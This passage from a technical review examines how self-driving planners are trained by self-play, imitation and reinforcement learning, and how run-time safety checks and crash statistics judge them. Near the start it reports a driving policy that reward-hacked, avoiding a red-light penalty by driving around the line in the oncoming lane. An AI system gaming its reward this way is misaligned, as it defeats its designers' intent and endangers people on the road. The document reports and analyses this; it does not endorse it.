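The other 16% were reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward in a way that its designers did not intend. The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised vehicles for crossing it. The policy avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive around the line. The researchers suggest also penalising vehicles for driving through the junction on red. Gigaflow committed very few red-light violations even though its reward seems to have been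 similar, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

The stop-sign violations had a simpler cause. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers did not penalize failing to stop. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, the car had no other vehicle to yield to. In 24%, the car yielded but stopped in the wrong place. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

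The policy also yielded unreliably at yield lines. In 63 tests on the Tartu map, two copies of the policy approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and the other behind a yield line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome only once, so the copies were deciding who went first largely without using the traffic rules.

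When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 tests. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the person in 71% and cut in front in 15%. Training discouraged the policy from hitting pedestrians but gave it no incentive to let them go first. The reward function gave no points for yielding, and pedestrians in training followed fixed paths whatever the cars did, so stopping for someone never helped that person to cross.

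### Possible reasons for the gap

Sisask et al. found in early experiments that larger models performed little better, so limited training experience may explain the shortfall better than model size does. Gigaflow was trained on 15 times as much experience as Deep Sets and 167 times as much as the Transformer, and it mastered many difficult manoeuvres only after 90 million km or more.

Differences in the training maps may also contribute to the gap. Gigaflow trained on variants of the CARLA maps, while the Tartu models sometimes stopped halfway through tight CARLA turns, perhaps because they had never trained on similar ones. The two projects also used different network designs, time steps and reward details. Nobody has yet trained a series of models while changing one of these factors at a time, so the cause of the gap remains partly unknown.

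### How copies come to rely on one another

In self-play, a policy gets a high return if it drives well among copies of itself. Those copies behave the same way it does, so the other vehicle may always make room for a risky manoeuvre, which makes the manoeuvre safe in training.

Suppose that pulling out in front of another car earns 1 point if the other driver brakes and loses 100 if not. If q is the probability that the other driver doesn't brake, the expected reward is

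(1 − q) − 100q = 1 − 101q,

which is positive when q is below about 1%. If copies of the policy fail to brake only once in 1,000 times, pulling out earns 0.9 points on average, and training reinforces it. If human drivers fail to brake once in 50 times, the same manoeuvre loses about 1 point on average. The policy has no way to learn this from its copies.

Copies of a policy can also settle on an arbitrary convention. At a narrow gap, it doesn't matter which car goes first as long as both drivers agree. The copies will all agree, but a human driver may expect the opposite order.

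The Tartu models showed signs of this dependence. In CARLA, they sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked and then remained stopped because neither gave way. In Waymax, 11% of the 56 failures the researchers reviewed happened when the model's car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

Random reward functions reduce the problem by putting some uncooperative drivers in the simulation. In the Tartu training data, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the weights are independent, only about 19% of pairs include such a vehicle. But randomisation prepares the policy only for the kinds of bad driving its designers included.

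A policy may not need to train among copies of itself either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that trained as the only learner in mixed traffic with versions that drove among up to ten copies of themselves, and found similar average scores.

### Adding a little human data

The most direct cure is to show the policy how people drive. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a small network to imitate recorded drivers. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for choosing actions very differently from the imitator. Training minimises

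L = L_PPO + λ E[D_KL(τ ‖ π)],

where L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss, τ is the imitator, π is the new policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) log[τ(a)/π(a)].

For example, suppose the imitator brakes 90% of the time and swerves otherwise. A policy that brakes half the time has a divergence of 0.37, while one that brakes 10% of the time has a divergence of 1.76. The policy can still depart from human habits if this improves its reward enough. The reward was 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

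The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 scenarios where the other road users replayed recorded human movements. At-fault collisions are those that the policy caused.

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
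| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two-thirds, but the policy left the road more than twice as often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. An imitation model trained on 52 days of data had at-fault collisions in 1.6% of scenarios.

The remaining crashes were also much less severe. With human data, only about 1 of 62 at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with about 50 of 213 without it. One reason is that the policy drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to complete a scenario instead of 3.8.

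In the 200 most difficult scenarios, however, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some were almost impossible to avoid because a replayed car cut in abruptly. The policy trained without human data collided with copies of itself in 1.0% of scenarios and with replayed road users in 2.7%, which is consistent with it relying on others to cooperate. Part of the difference may arise because replayed road users can't react.

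### Learning from a model of human driving

Another approach guides self-play with a larger model of human traffic. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) rewards the self-play policy for actions to which this model assigns high probability, and penalises divergence from the model's probabilities. The traffic model uses the whole scene during training, but the finished policy needs only information about the area near its own vehicle.

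SPACeR scored 0.741 on Waymo's test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, up from 0.710 for plain self-play. For pedestrians and cyclists, the score rose from 0.648 to 0.729. CAT-K, the best imitation model in the comparison, scored 0.766 overall, but the SPACeR policy was about one-fiftieth the size and simulated traffic nine times as fast. The guide doesn't need to be very good, since one that scored only 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732.

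A high realism score does not prove that a policy drives safely, because the test compares simulated movements with a recording. A car that safely continues straight can lose points because the recorded driver turned into a car park. If sensor noise makes two recorded vehicles appear to collide, a simulation that repeats the collision scores higher than one that avoids it. Chang and colleagues developed their policies mainly to provide realistic traffic for testing other planners.

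### More varied roads and road users

Other projects train without human demonstrations and make the simulation more varied instead. *TerraZero* (2026) generates its own driving scenarios on road layouts based on real maps. Its simulator runs 1.3 million agent-steps per second on one graphics processor, each step being one decision by one road user. The policies transferred to new cities without further training, and drove on the left where local traffic does, without being explicitly taught to.

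*SHRED* (2026) gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists different ways of moving, rewards and kinds of destination. In Gigaflow, by contrast, a pedestrian is essentially a very small, manoeuvrable car. More realistic pedestrians could help with the crosswalk failures in Tartu, provided they respond when a car stops for them.

### From lists of objects to camera images

The Gigaflow and Tartu policies receive a list of nearby road users, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Sisask et al. plan to add hidden objects and detection errors to their simulator. Researchers are also trying to train policies directly on images, but rendering an image for every vehicle at every step slows down self-play.

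*Pictura* (2026) reduces the computation needed by drawing a simple view from each vehicle, with the same perspective as a camera image but without colour, texture or lighting. The policy can therefore learn from a camera-like view during self-play, though real images still look very different.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes Gigapixel, a system that uses self-play to train a planner that works from camera views. In one example, the car starts close to the edge of the road. The planner trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the same planner trained by imitation drifts off the road. Self-play often puts vehicles in such positions, which are rare in recordings of human driving.

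### Training in reconstructed streets

*RAD* (2025), from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese driving-technology company Horizon Robotics, used a different method to produce realistic images. It rebuilt real streets with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs and can show it from new camera positions. A policy practised in these reconstructions by reinforcement learning, while an imitation objective kept it close to human driving. It collided a third as often as methods trained only by imitation.

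Its successor, *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), divides the work between two networks. A generator first learns to propose trajectories from about 50,000 hours of human driving, and a discriminator learns by reinforcement learning which to choose. The generator then learns from what happened in simulation to speed up or slow down while keeping the same path.

The safety reward depends on the most dangerous moment of each drive:

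r = min over t of (T_t − T_max),

where T_t is the time until a collision if the car continues on its planned course, up to a limit of T_max. A drive with one near miss therefore scores badly even if it is otherwise safe. A separate reward keeps the car's progress close to that of the human driver.

To train faster, RAD-2 skips image rendering. It takes the overhead map of features that the perception network produced from a recorded drive, then shifts and rotates it to match the simulated car's new position. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so this is reinforcement learning but not self-play.

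RAD-2 collided in 23.4% of 512 clips chosen for their high collision risk, compared with 53.3% for a similar planner trained only by imitation. The at-fault collision rates were 9.2% and 26.4%, respectively. The improvement over RAD was smaller: in 256 reconstructed scenes, RAD-2 collided in 25.0% and RAD in 28.1%, a difference of eight scenes.

### Evidence from real roads

RAD-2 has also driven a real vehicle, and Gao, Chen and colleagues report that it felt safer and drove more smoothly in complex city traffic. Passengers' impressions can help judge comfort but can't establish a crash rate. The result is also weak evidence about self-play, since the planner first learned from 50,000 hours of human driving and then trained among recorded vehicles.

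Gigaflow's results come entirely from simulation, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say researchers must transfer such policies to real vehicles before making claims about how well they work there. Sisask et al. consider their own collision and off-road rates too high for real traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well their results would transfer to real roads.

Some companies already use self-play to develop commercial systems. Like Mobileye, the self-driving truck company Plus combines self-play with a separate safety layer. The learned planner in its SuperDrive system proposes several trajectories, and the safety layer checks them for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck follows one (Plus, 2026). The company's description of how it intends to catch unsafe plans is not evidence of how often its trucks crash.

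## Waymo's learned driver and the separate check on its plans

Waymo's driverless taxis also pair a planner that practises in simulation with a safety layer that can block its plans. The company described this system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). The two posts give similar accounts of how the planner learns but differ on the safety layer in a way that affects how much protection it can offer.

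### The Driver, the Simulator and the Critic

The system starts from the Waymo Foundation Model, a large neural network that interprets sensor data and predicts how traffic will develop. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A slower part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this model can prompt the taxi to turn around even if the lanes are physically clear. Both parts feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the taxi's trajectory.

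The parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. Training can therefore adjust all the parts together to improve the final plan, as in end-to-end driving. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and lanes, which other software can use to check a plan.

Waymo adapts the Foundation Model to three jobs. The Driver plans the taxi's path, the Simulator generates traffic in which to train the Driver, and the Critic evaluates the Driver's performance. Each begins as a large teacher model that is too big for everyday use. Waymo then trains a smaller student model to reproduce the teacher's outputs, a process called distillation, and the student Driver runs in the taxi. The teacher's outputs can contain more information than a recording of human driving, which might show only that a human waited behind a van, while the teacher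 can indicate that waiting was slightly better than overtaking. But a smaller network has less capacity for rare situations, and Waymo gives no figures for what the students lose.

Waymo trains the Driver in simulation with reinforcement learning. It also uses the Critic to flag poor driving by the taxis on the road, then generates better alternatives for the Driver to train on. This second method resembles DAgger because the training data come from situations that the Driver itself reached. Waymo tests each correction in the Simulator and puts the new Driver into service only after a safety review.

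Waymo has not published the reward function in either post, so outsiders can't calculate its indifference point or tell how it weighs a crash against a delay.

### Adding rewards to human examples

Waymo's researchers tested a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning several years earlier. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a planner on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Training maximised

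E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a|s)].

The first term is the expected return. The second is larger when the policy π gives a high probability to the action a that the human driver took in the recorded state s, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The policy learns from both terms in common situations, but relies mainly on the reward in rare ones because it has few human examples of them.

The reward function consisted of two penalties. The car lost up to 1 point per time step as its gap to the nearest vehicle shrank from 1 metre to zero, and up to 2 points per step for approaching or crossing the edge of the road. It earned no points for progress, so a car standing still in an empty lane would lose nothing. The policy learned to move through imitation, so the engineers had to specify only what to avoid.

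To find hard cases, the researchers trained another network to predict whether an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash in each ten-second scenario. All the methods did best when trained on the hardest 10% of scenarios. The table shows how often each method collided or left the road after this training, and how far it drove compared with the human.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance, all scenarios |
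|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenarios, the combined method failed 38% less often than the best imitation method, or roughly 31 times instead of 51 in about 1,200 test scenarios. Across all scenarios, it covered less distance and failed slightly more often, although the difference in failures is within the variation between training runs. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of that distance without making the car much less safe.

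Other road users replayed their recorded movements, which probably hid some of the improvement. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of the closed-loop imitation method. In 15 of the combined method's failures, but only 6 of the imitation method's, the car had departed from the recorded drive and a replayed vehicle ran into it. However, the combined method crashed 7 times after moving into another lane when it should not have, which the imitation method never did. The reward function did not penalize such lane changes.

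Lu and colleagues noted that a rule-based fallback could be added to their planner but left this to future work. Waymo has not said whether today's Driver uses the same algorithm.

### How a run-time check works

A run-time check lets a company use a planner whose safety nobody can prove. The planner proposes a trajectory, and a simpler component tests it against a set of rules. The car follows the plan if it passes; otherwise a fallback takes over, perhaps by braking in the lane. Control engineers have called this arrangement the Simplex architecture since the 1990s. The planner can be as complicated as its designers like, because the safety argument depends on the check and the fallback, which are small enough to analyse.

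In the delivery-van example, both cars are travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. Suppose passing the van would put the self-driving car in the opposite lane for 4 seconds. Together, the two cars cover 89 metres in that time, so the oncoming car must be at least that far away, plus a margin. If it is only 70 metres away, the check rejects the plan and the car stops behind the van.

Like Mobileye's rules, the check depends on correct perception, and it also needs a complete set of rules. Waymo's taxis have illegally passed stationary school buses. Rules about distance would not prevent this, because the car may not come close to hitting anyone. Every added rule can also block a sensible plan. A ban on crossing the centre line, for instance, would leave the car stuck behind the van even on an empty road.

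Rejecting a plan helps only if the car still has a safe alternative. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 15.4 metres to stop. It can do so when the van is 30 metres ahead, but not if the rejection comes 1.5 seconds later. One solution is to approve a plan only if the car could still stop safely after following the first part of it. The car keeps that stop as a fallback until the next plan passes the check. As in Mobileye's proof for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, each step then leaves a safe option for the next, if the assumptions about other road users hold. However, stopping may not be safe everywhere, and stopping in a freeway lane can cause a crash.

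False alarms limit how strict the check can be. A planner that proposes ten trajectories a second produces 36,000 an hour. If the check wrongly rejects one good plan in 100,000, it interrupts the drive about every 2.8 hours. If the planner makes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 hours, there are about 360 false alarms for each dangerous plan. When the fallback is hard braking, false alarms also endanger the traffic behind.

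### Why independence matters

A check adds the most protection when it doesn't fail in the same situations as the planner. The rate at which dangerous plans get through is

rate of dangerous plans × P(check approves | plan is dangerous).

Suppose the planner produces a dangerous plan once in 1,000 hours and the check misses one dangerous plan in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous plan passes the check once in a million hours. But suppose 5% of the dangerous plans arise because the perception software missed an object, and the check uses the same perception software. The check approves all of those plans, so one passes about every 20,000 hours. Better rules for the check can't improve this rate much, because the check has no information about the missed object.

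A check that uses the same perception as the planner is still useful. A neural planner may receive the correct position of a pedestrian and plan a path through her anyway, and a simple calculation can catch that mistake. The check gives little protection when the shared perception has her position wrong.

### Waymo's two descriptions

In a 2025 post, Waymo called its check a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer". It also said that the World Decoder generates both the taxi's trajectories and signals for validating them, and it listed validation as one use of the model's explicit descriptions of objects and lanes. The check therefore seems to get at least some of its information from the model that makes the plan. It may have other sources, but Waymo doesn't mention any.

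In 2026, Waymo described the layer as both independent and "AI-based". The company said the layer tests every proposed trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as "a hard backstop", according to Waymo.

A fixed limit and a learned check can be used together. A network could predict whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, and a fixed rule, based on the formula for stopping distance, could then be used to check whether the plan leaves enough room. The rule would be only as reliable as the prediction. Someone also has to decide how likely a collision must be before the layer intervenes.

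Waymo does not explain what reinforcement learning contributes. It could teach the layer to recognise situations that will soon become unavoidable crashes, as the value function V does in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It could also train an evasive manoeuvre to use after the layer rejects a plan. These uses need different evidence, because an error in the first might let a bad plan through, while an error in the second might make the car swerve into someone. Waymo also does not say what the taxi does after a rejection, or whether the alternative comes from the same Driver.

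In the junction simulation by Li and colleagues, a filter that adapted to the networks' uncertainty kept the car moving far better than one with fixed limits, which is a good reason to include learning. But a learned check is harder to analyse, so it loses part of the advantage of the Simplex design.

Shared training can also make the check less independent of the Driver. If both learn in a Simulator where no pedestrian ever turns back halfway across a road, neither learns to expect it. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic the Driver would risk "grading its own homework", but the Critic and the Driver both come from the Foundation Model, so they may have inherited the same blind spots. Waymo reduces this risk by using evidence from outside the model, including feedback from passengers and local communities and its engineers' own study of the most complicated cases.

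To judge the layer's independence, outsiders would need to know which sensors and networks it uses, how many of the Driver's dangerous plans it catches, and what caused the ones it misses. Waymo's crash rates don't provide this information, because they measure the Driver and the layer together.

### The case for a single network

Tesla and the British company Wayve object to dividing the driving task with hand-designed interfaces. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, argues in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that a conventional perception module reduces billions of measurements to a short list of objects and discards information the planner may need. The module also has to give the planner a measure of its uncertainty, which is very hard to do well. In a single network, information flows all the way to the steering and acceleration, so training can determine which information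 matters.

Elluswamy's second argument is that engineers can't write down all the values involved in driving. In one of his examples, a Tesla approaches a large puddle on a two-way road. Moving into the oncoming lane is usually worse than driving through the puddle, but here the driver can see far ahead and nobody is coming. Engineers would need rules for this trade-off in every possible situation, while a network can learn the judgement from human driving.

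In another example, a car ahead spins out of control on a motorway, hits a barrier and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. The Tesla starts braking at about 4 m/s² while the other car is still moving away from the Tesla's path. A simple prediction from the other car's current motion would not have shown danger. The network apparently learned from many similar events that a spinning car may come back.

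A network trained on varied data may also cope better with unfamiliar places. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy reports that the first version Tesla released in China had no Chinese training data, yet could reverse along a narrow mountain road to let another car pass. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that journalists were riding in a Nissan that used Wayve's software in Tokyo four months after the company first drove there. Kendall argues that every drive includes something new, so the ability to generalise is itself a safety requirement.

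These examples are good evidence of what the networks can do, but the companies chose them, and they don't show how often the networks fail. Elluswamy also says that driving with Tesla's software is twice as safe as driving manually, citing over 10 billion miles. A person supervised the software for nearly all of those miles, so the comparison measures the human and the software together.

Tesla can inspect its driving network by having it also output the positions of vehicles, the state of traffic lights or an explanation in words, which helps engineers find out why it made a mistake. Every car also has two computers that run copies of the networks and cross-check each other, and either can drive if the other fails. Because both run the same networks, this backup protects against a broken chip much better than against a misjudgement.

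Kendall is sceptical of adding a rule-based system to a learned one, which he says can produce "the worst of both worlds". He also thinks it naive to expect engineers to trace every decision of an intelligent machine to a single cause. But he accepts that more data alone will not remove a network's hallucinations (confident outputs with no basis in the scene), and that the architecture must be functionally safe.

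Waymo agrees with much of this. It has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, which it connects through embeddings and trains end to end. But it objects to letting the network's output control the car unchecked. Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of Waymo's vehicle software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. He gave no test results in the interview. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its long head start.

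The argument about lost information applies most strongly to a planner that receives only a list of objects. It applies less strongly to a check that comes after the planner, since the planner can still use everything the sensors detect. But a check with a simpler view of the road may reject a good plan based on fuller information, as a strict rule about the centre line would at the puddle. Whether a check makes driving safer depends on how many dangerous plans it stops and how many good ones it rejects, and neither side has published those numbers.

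Mobileye argued earlier against end-to-end driving in *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving*. It expected such a system to reach perhaps a few hours between failures, with each further tenfold improvement becoming harder. By June 2026, Tesla was running driverless taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas, so the technology has moved well beyond the demonstrations Mobileye was criticising, although running a driverless service does not establish how rare its serious failures are.

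### Other ways to combine learning and rules

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, claims more clearly than Waymo that its safety check is independent of the main driving system. Zoox (2026) describes a collision checker that tests the main system's planned trajectory "using its own perception and algorithms" and decides whether to intervene. The Next Web (2026) reports that the checker can veto the plan. Separate perception should catch some objects that the main system misses, although fog or a blocked view could still cause both to miss the same object.

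A vehicle with several safety systems can still have gaps in its protection. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), published by NHTSA, gives Zoox's account of a fault that affected vehicles when they were stopped or barely moving. In rare cases, a vehicle could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Zoox had a separate system for detecting impacts, but that would not help someone who had not yet been hit. The report doesn't explain what the collision checker would have done.

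NVIDIA sells carmakers a system with two complete sets of driving software: an end-to-end network called Alpamayo and a conventional perception and planning system with a safety certificate. According to TechInformed's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), both run in parallel, and a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to the conventional system when confidence is low. Turing Post reports that the conventional system also provides verification and explicit limits.

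This gives the car a fallback that can drive, which is better than just braking. But a network can be confident and wrong, especially in situations unlike its training data, so a switch that relied on the network's own confidence would fail in some of the cases where a fallback is most important. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* page also mentions independent safety checks on Alpamayo, which could catch such errors. The version in the Mercedes-Benz CLA is a driver-assistance system, so a person still supervises it.

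Some developers have added only a few rules to a learned planner. Niendorf and Agon (2021), in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*, describe a planner trained on human driving at Woven Planet, a Toyota company. A small rule-based layer guaranteed certain behaviours, such as stopping a minimum distance before a red light. This let the team put the planner on public roads while it was still improving, but the layer covered only the behaviours the engineers had listed.

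The safety check can also come before the learned component. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a search program to find a set of safe trajectories and a neural network to choose the most human-like one. The network can make the ride awkward, but it can't select a path that the search has ruled out. The search still has to include a good option, and which paths it treats as safe depends on its predictions. The team at Motional, a driverless-taxi developer, tested the planner on more than 500 miles of real roads around Las Vegas, which is enough to show that it works in traffic but far too little to measure a crash rate.

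### DriveSafer's reduction in failures

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) provides some of the missing numbers for a research planner. Sural and Rajkumar started from DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end model that refines a few typical trajectories into a plan for the next four seconds. They tested it on NAVSIM, the benchmark that scores plans without carrying them out. They counted a plan as a catastrophic failure if it hit a moving road user, left the drivable area or went in a badly wrong direction.

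In training, the researchers added penalties for leaving the road, getting too close to other road users and moving abruptly. During driving, the system takes the model's top-ranked plan and creates variants with slightly different headings, speeds and sideways positions. It adds the model's second- and third-ranked plans, scores all the plans using a map and the predicted movements of other road users, and picks the safest.

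Catastrophic failures fell from 653 to 340 in 12,146 scenes, a reduction of 48%. The planner's progress score, which reflects the average distance it covered, rose from 82.2 to 84.4.

Nearly all of the improvement came from keeping plans on the road. Plans that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while failures for other reasons alone fell only from 205 to 186. The score for avoiding collisions barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3. This pattern fits the argument about independence, because the run-time step used a map that did not depend on the planner's view of the scene, but took its predictions of other road users from the planner's own network. However, Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined effect of the training and run-time changes, so the training penalties may explain part of the difference.

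The run-time step also has no separate fallback. It always picks the best available plan, even if all the plans are dangerous. The final system still failed in about 1 scene in 36.

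## Measuring rare crashes: Waymo's mileage record and accelerated testing

Sural and Rajkumar could measure an improvement because their planner failed in hundreds of scenes. Driverless taxis seriously injure people so rarely that even a large fleet may need years of driving to show whether it is safer than human drivers. A developer can keep counting crashes until there are enough for a comparison, as Waymo does. It can also test its software in a simulator where dangerous situations are much more common than on the road, then correct the result for the difference.

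### The rule of three

Suppose that a fleet has driven N miles without a death and that its true rate is λ deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λN),

which is 5% when λN is about 3. A fleet with a rate above 3/N would therefore have had at least one death with a probability of over 95%. Statisticians call 3/N the 95% upper bound on the rate, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three.

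About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet has to drive 3/(1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this argument about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They used a death rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 mph.

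A single death raises the requirement from 250 to about 395 million miles, because the upper bound on the death rate after one death is 4.74/N. Estimating the rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below some limit. An estimate within 20% of the true rate takes about 100 recorded deaths, or roughly 8 billion miles if the fleet is as safe as human drivers.

Less severe crashes are more common, so a fleet's rate can be compared with the human rate much sooner. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive without an event of each kind to show that its rate is below the human one. The first three rates are benchmarks Waymo uses for city streets and count vehicles in crashes. The last is a national rate and counts people killed.

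| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |

A real fleet will have some injury crashes, so it needs more miles than this, but still far fewer than it would need to measure deaths. However, a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of fatal ones. A planner might be excellent at avoiding minor collisions at junctions and still drive into a stationary truck at full speed once in 50 million miles.

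### Waymo's results to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance.

| Crash outcome | Waymo per million miles | Humans per million miles | Reduction |
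|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo's rates by city imply that it had three, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, while human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three is compatible with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo marks a case as unknown if it can't get the police report in time. If two such cases turned out to be serious, the estimate would fall from 95% to 91%.

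Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. The evidence is strongest in Los Angeles, where, by the rule of three, 67 million miles give an upper bound of 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. The bound in Austin is 0.14, only slightly below the human rate of 0.17. In Atlanta, where Waymo has driven just 8.6 million miles, the bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the result doesn't yet show any improvement.

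The evidence on injury crashes is much firmer. Waymo had about 183, compared with an expected 1,024. When Waymo announced these results on 24 September 2026, it said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming that each avoided crash would have injured at least one person. But 841 is a central estimate of the number of avoided crashes, so the true number could be lower.

The reductions vary with the type of crash:

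| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and in most of these another driver probably hit the taxi. An independent study found that Waymo's taxis ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, according to Smart Cities Dive. A planner can influence how often the taxi is hit from behind, for example by braking more gently, but it has more control over whether the taxi hits the vehicle ahead. Waymo also had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an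 expected 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Building a fair human benchmark

Two earlier comparisons using similar methods passed peer review. In the first, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles than expected of human drivers. The second covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed at around 80% while the distance has grown almost fortyfold since the first study, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

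Waymo takes its human crash rates from police records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Some districts are more dangerous than others, so it weights the human rate by where its taxis drive. The resulting human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix, so location makes a large difference. The weighting doesn't account for the time of day because the traffic counts are annual averages.

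Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo has to report even small ones to the federal government. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury crash rate upward, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, although human drivers probably fail to report some of those too.

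The choice of unit can also distort the comparison. Most human crashes involve two vehicles whose miles are both in the traffic counts, but a Waymo crash usually involves only one Waymo. The national rate in 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's fleet with the crash rate would make it look almost twice as dangerous as it is, so Waymo uses the crashed-vehicle rate.

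### An independent count of the crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for 2021 to 2024. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met that standard in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

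At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so the judgements would have to be badly wrong to remove the difference. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes that meet the legal threshold, which probably biases the comparison against Waymo. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost identical to Waymo's figure.

The results by city agree less well. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may explain the low San Francisco figure. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but it had driven relatively few miles there.

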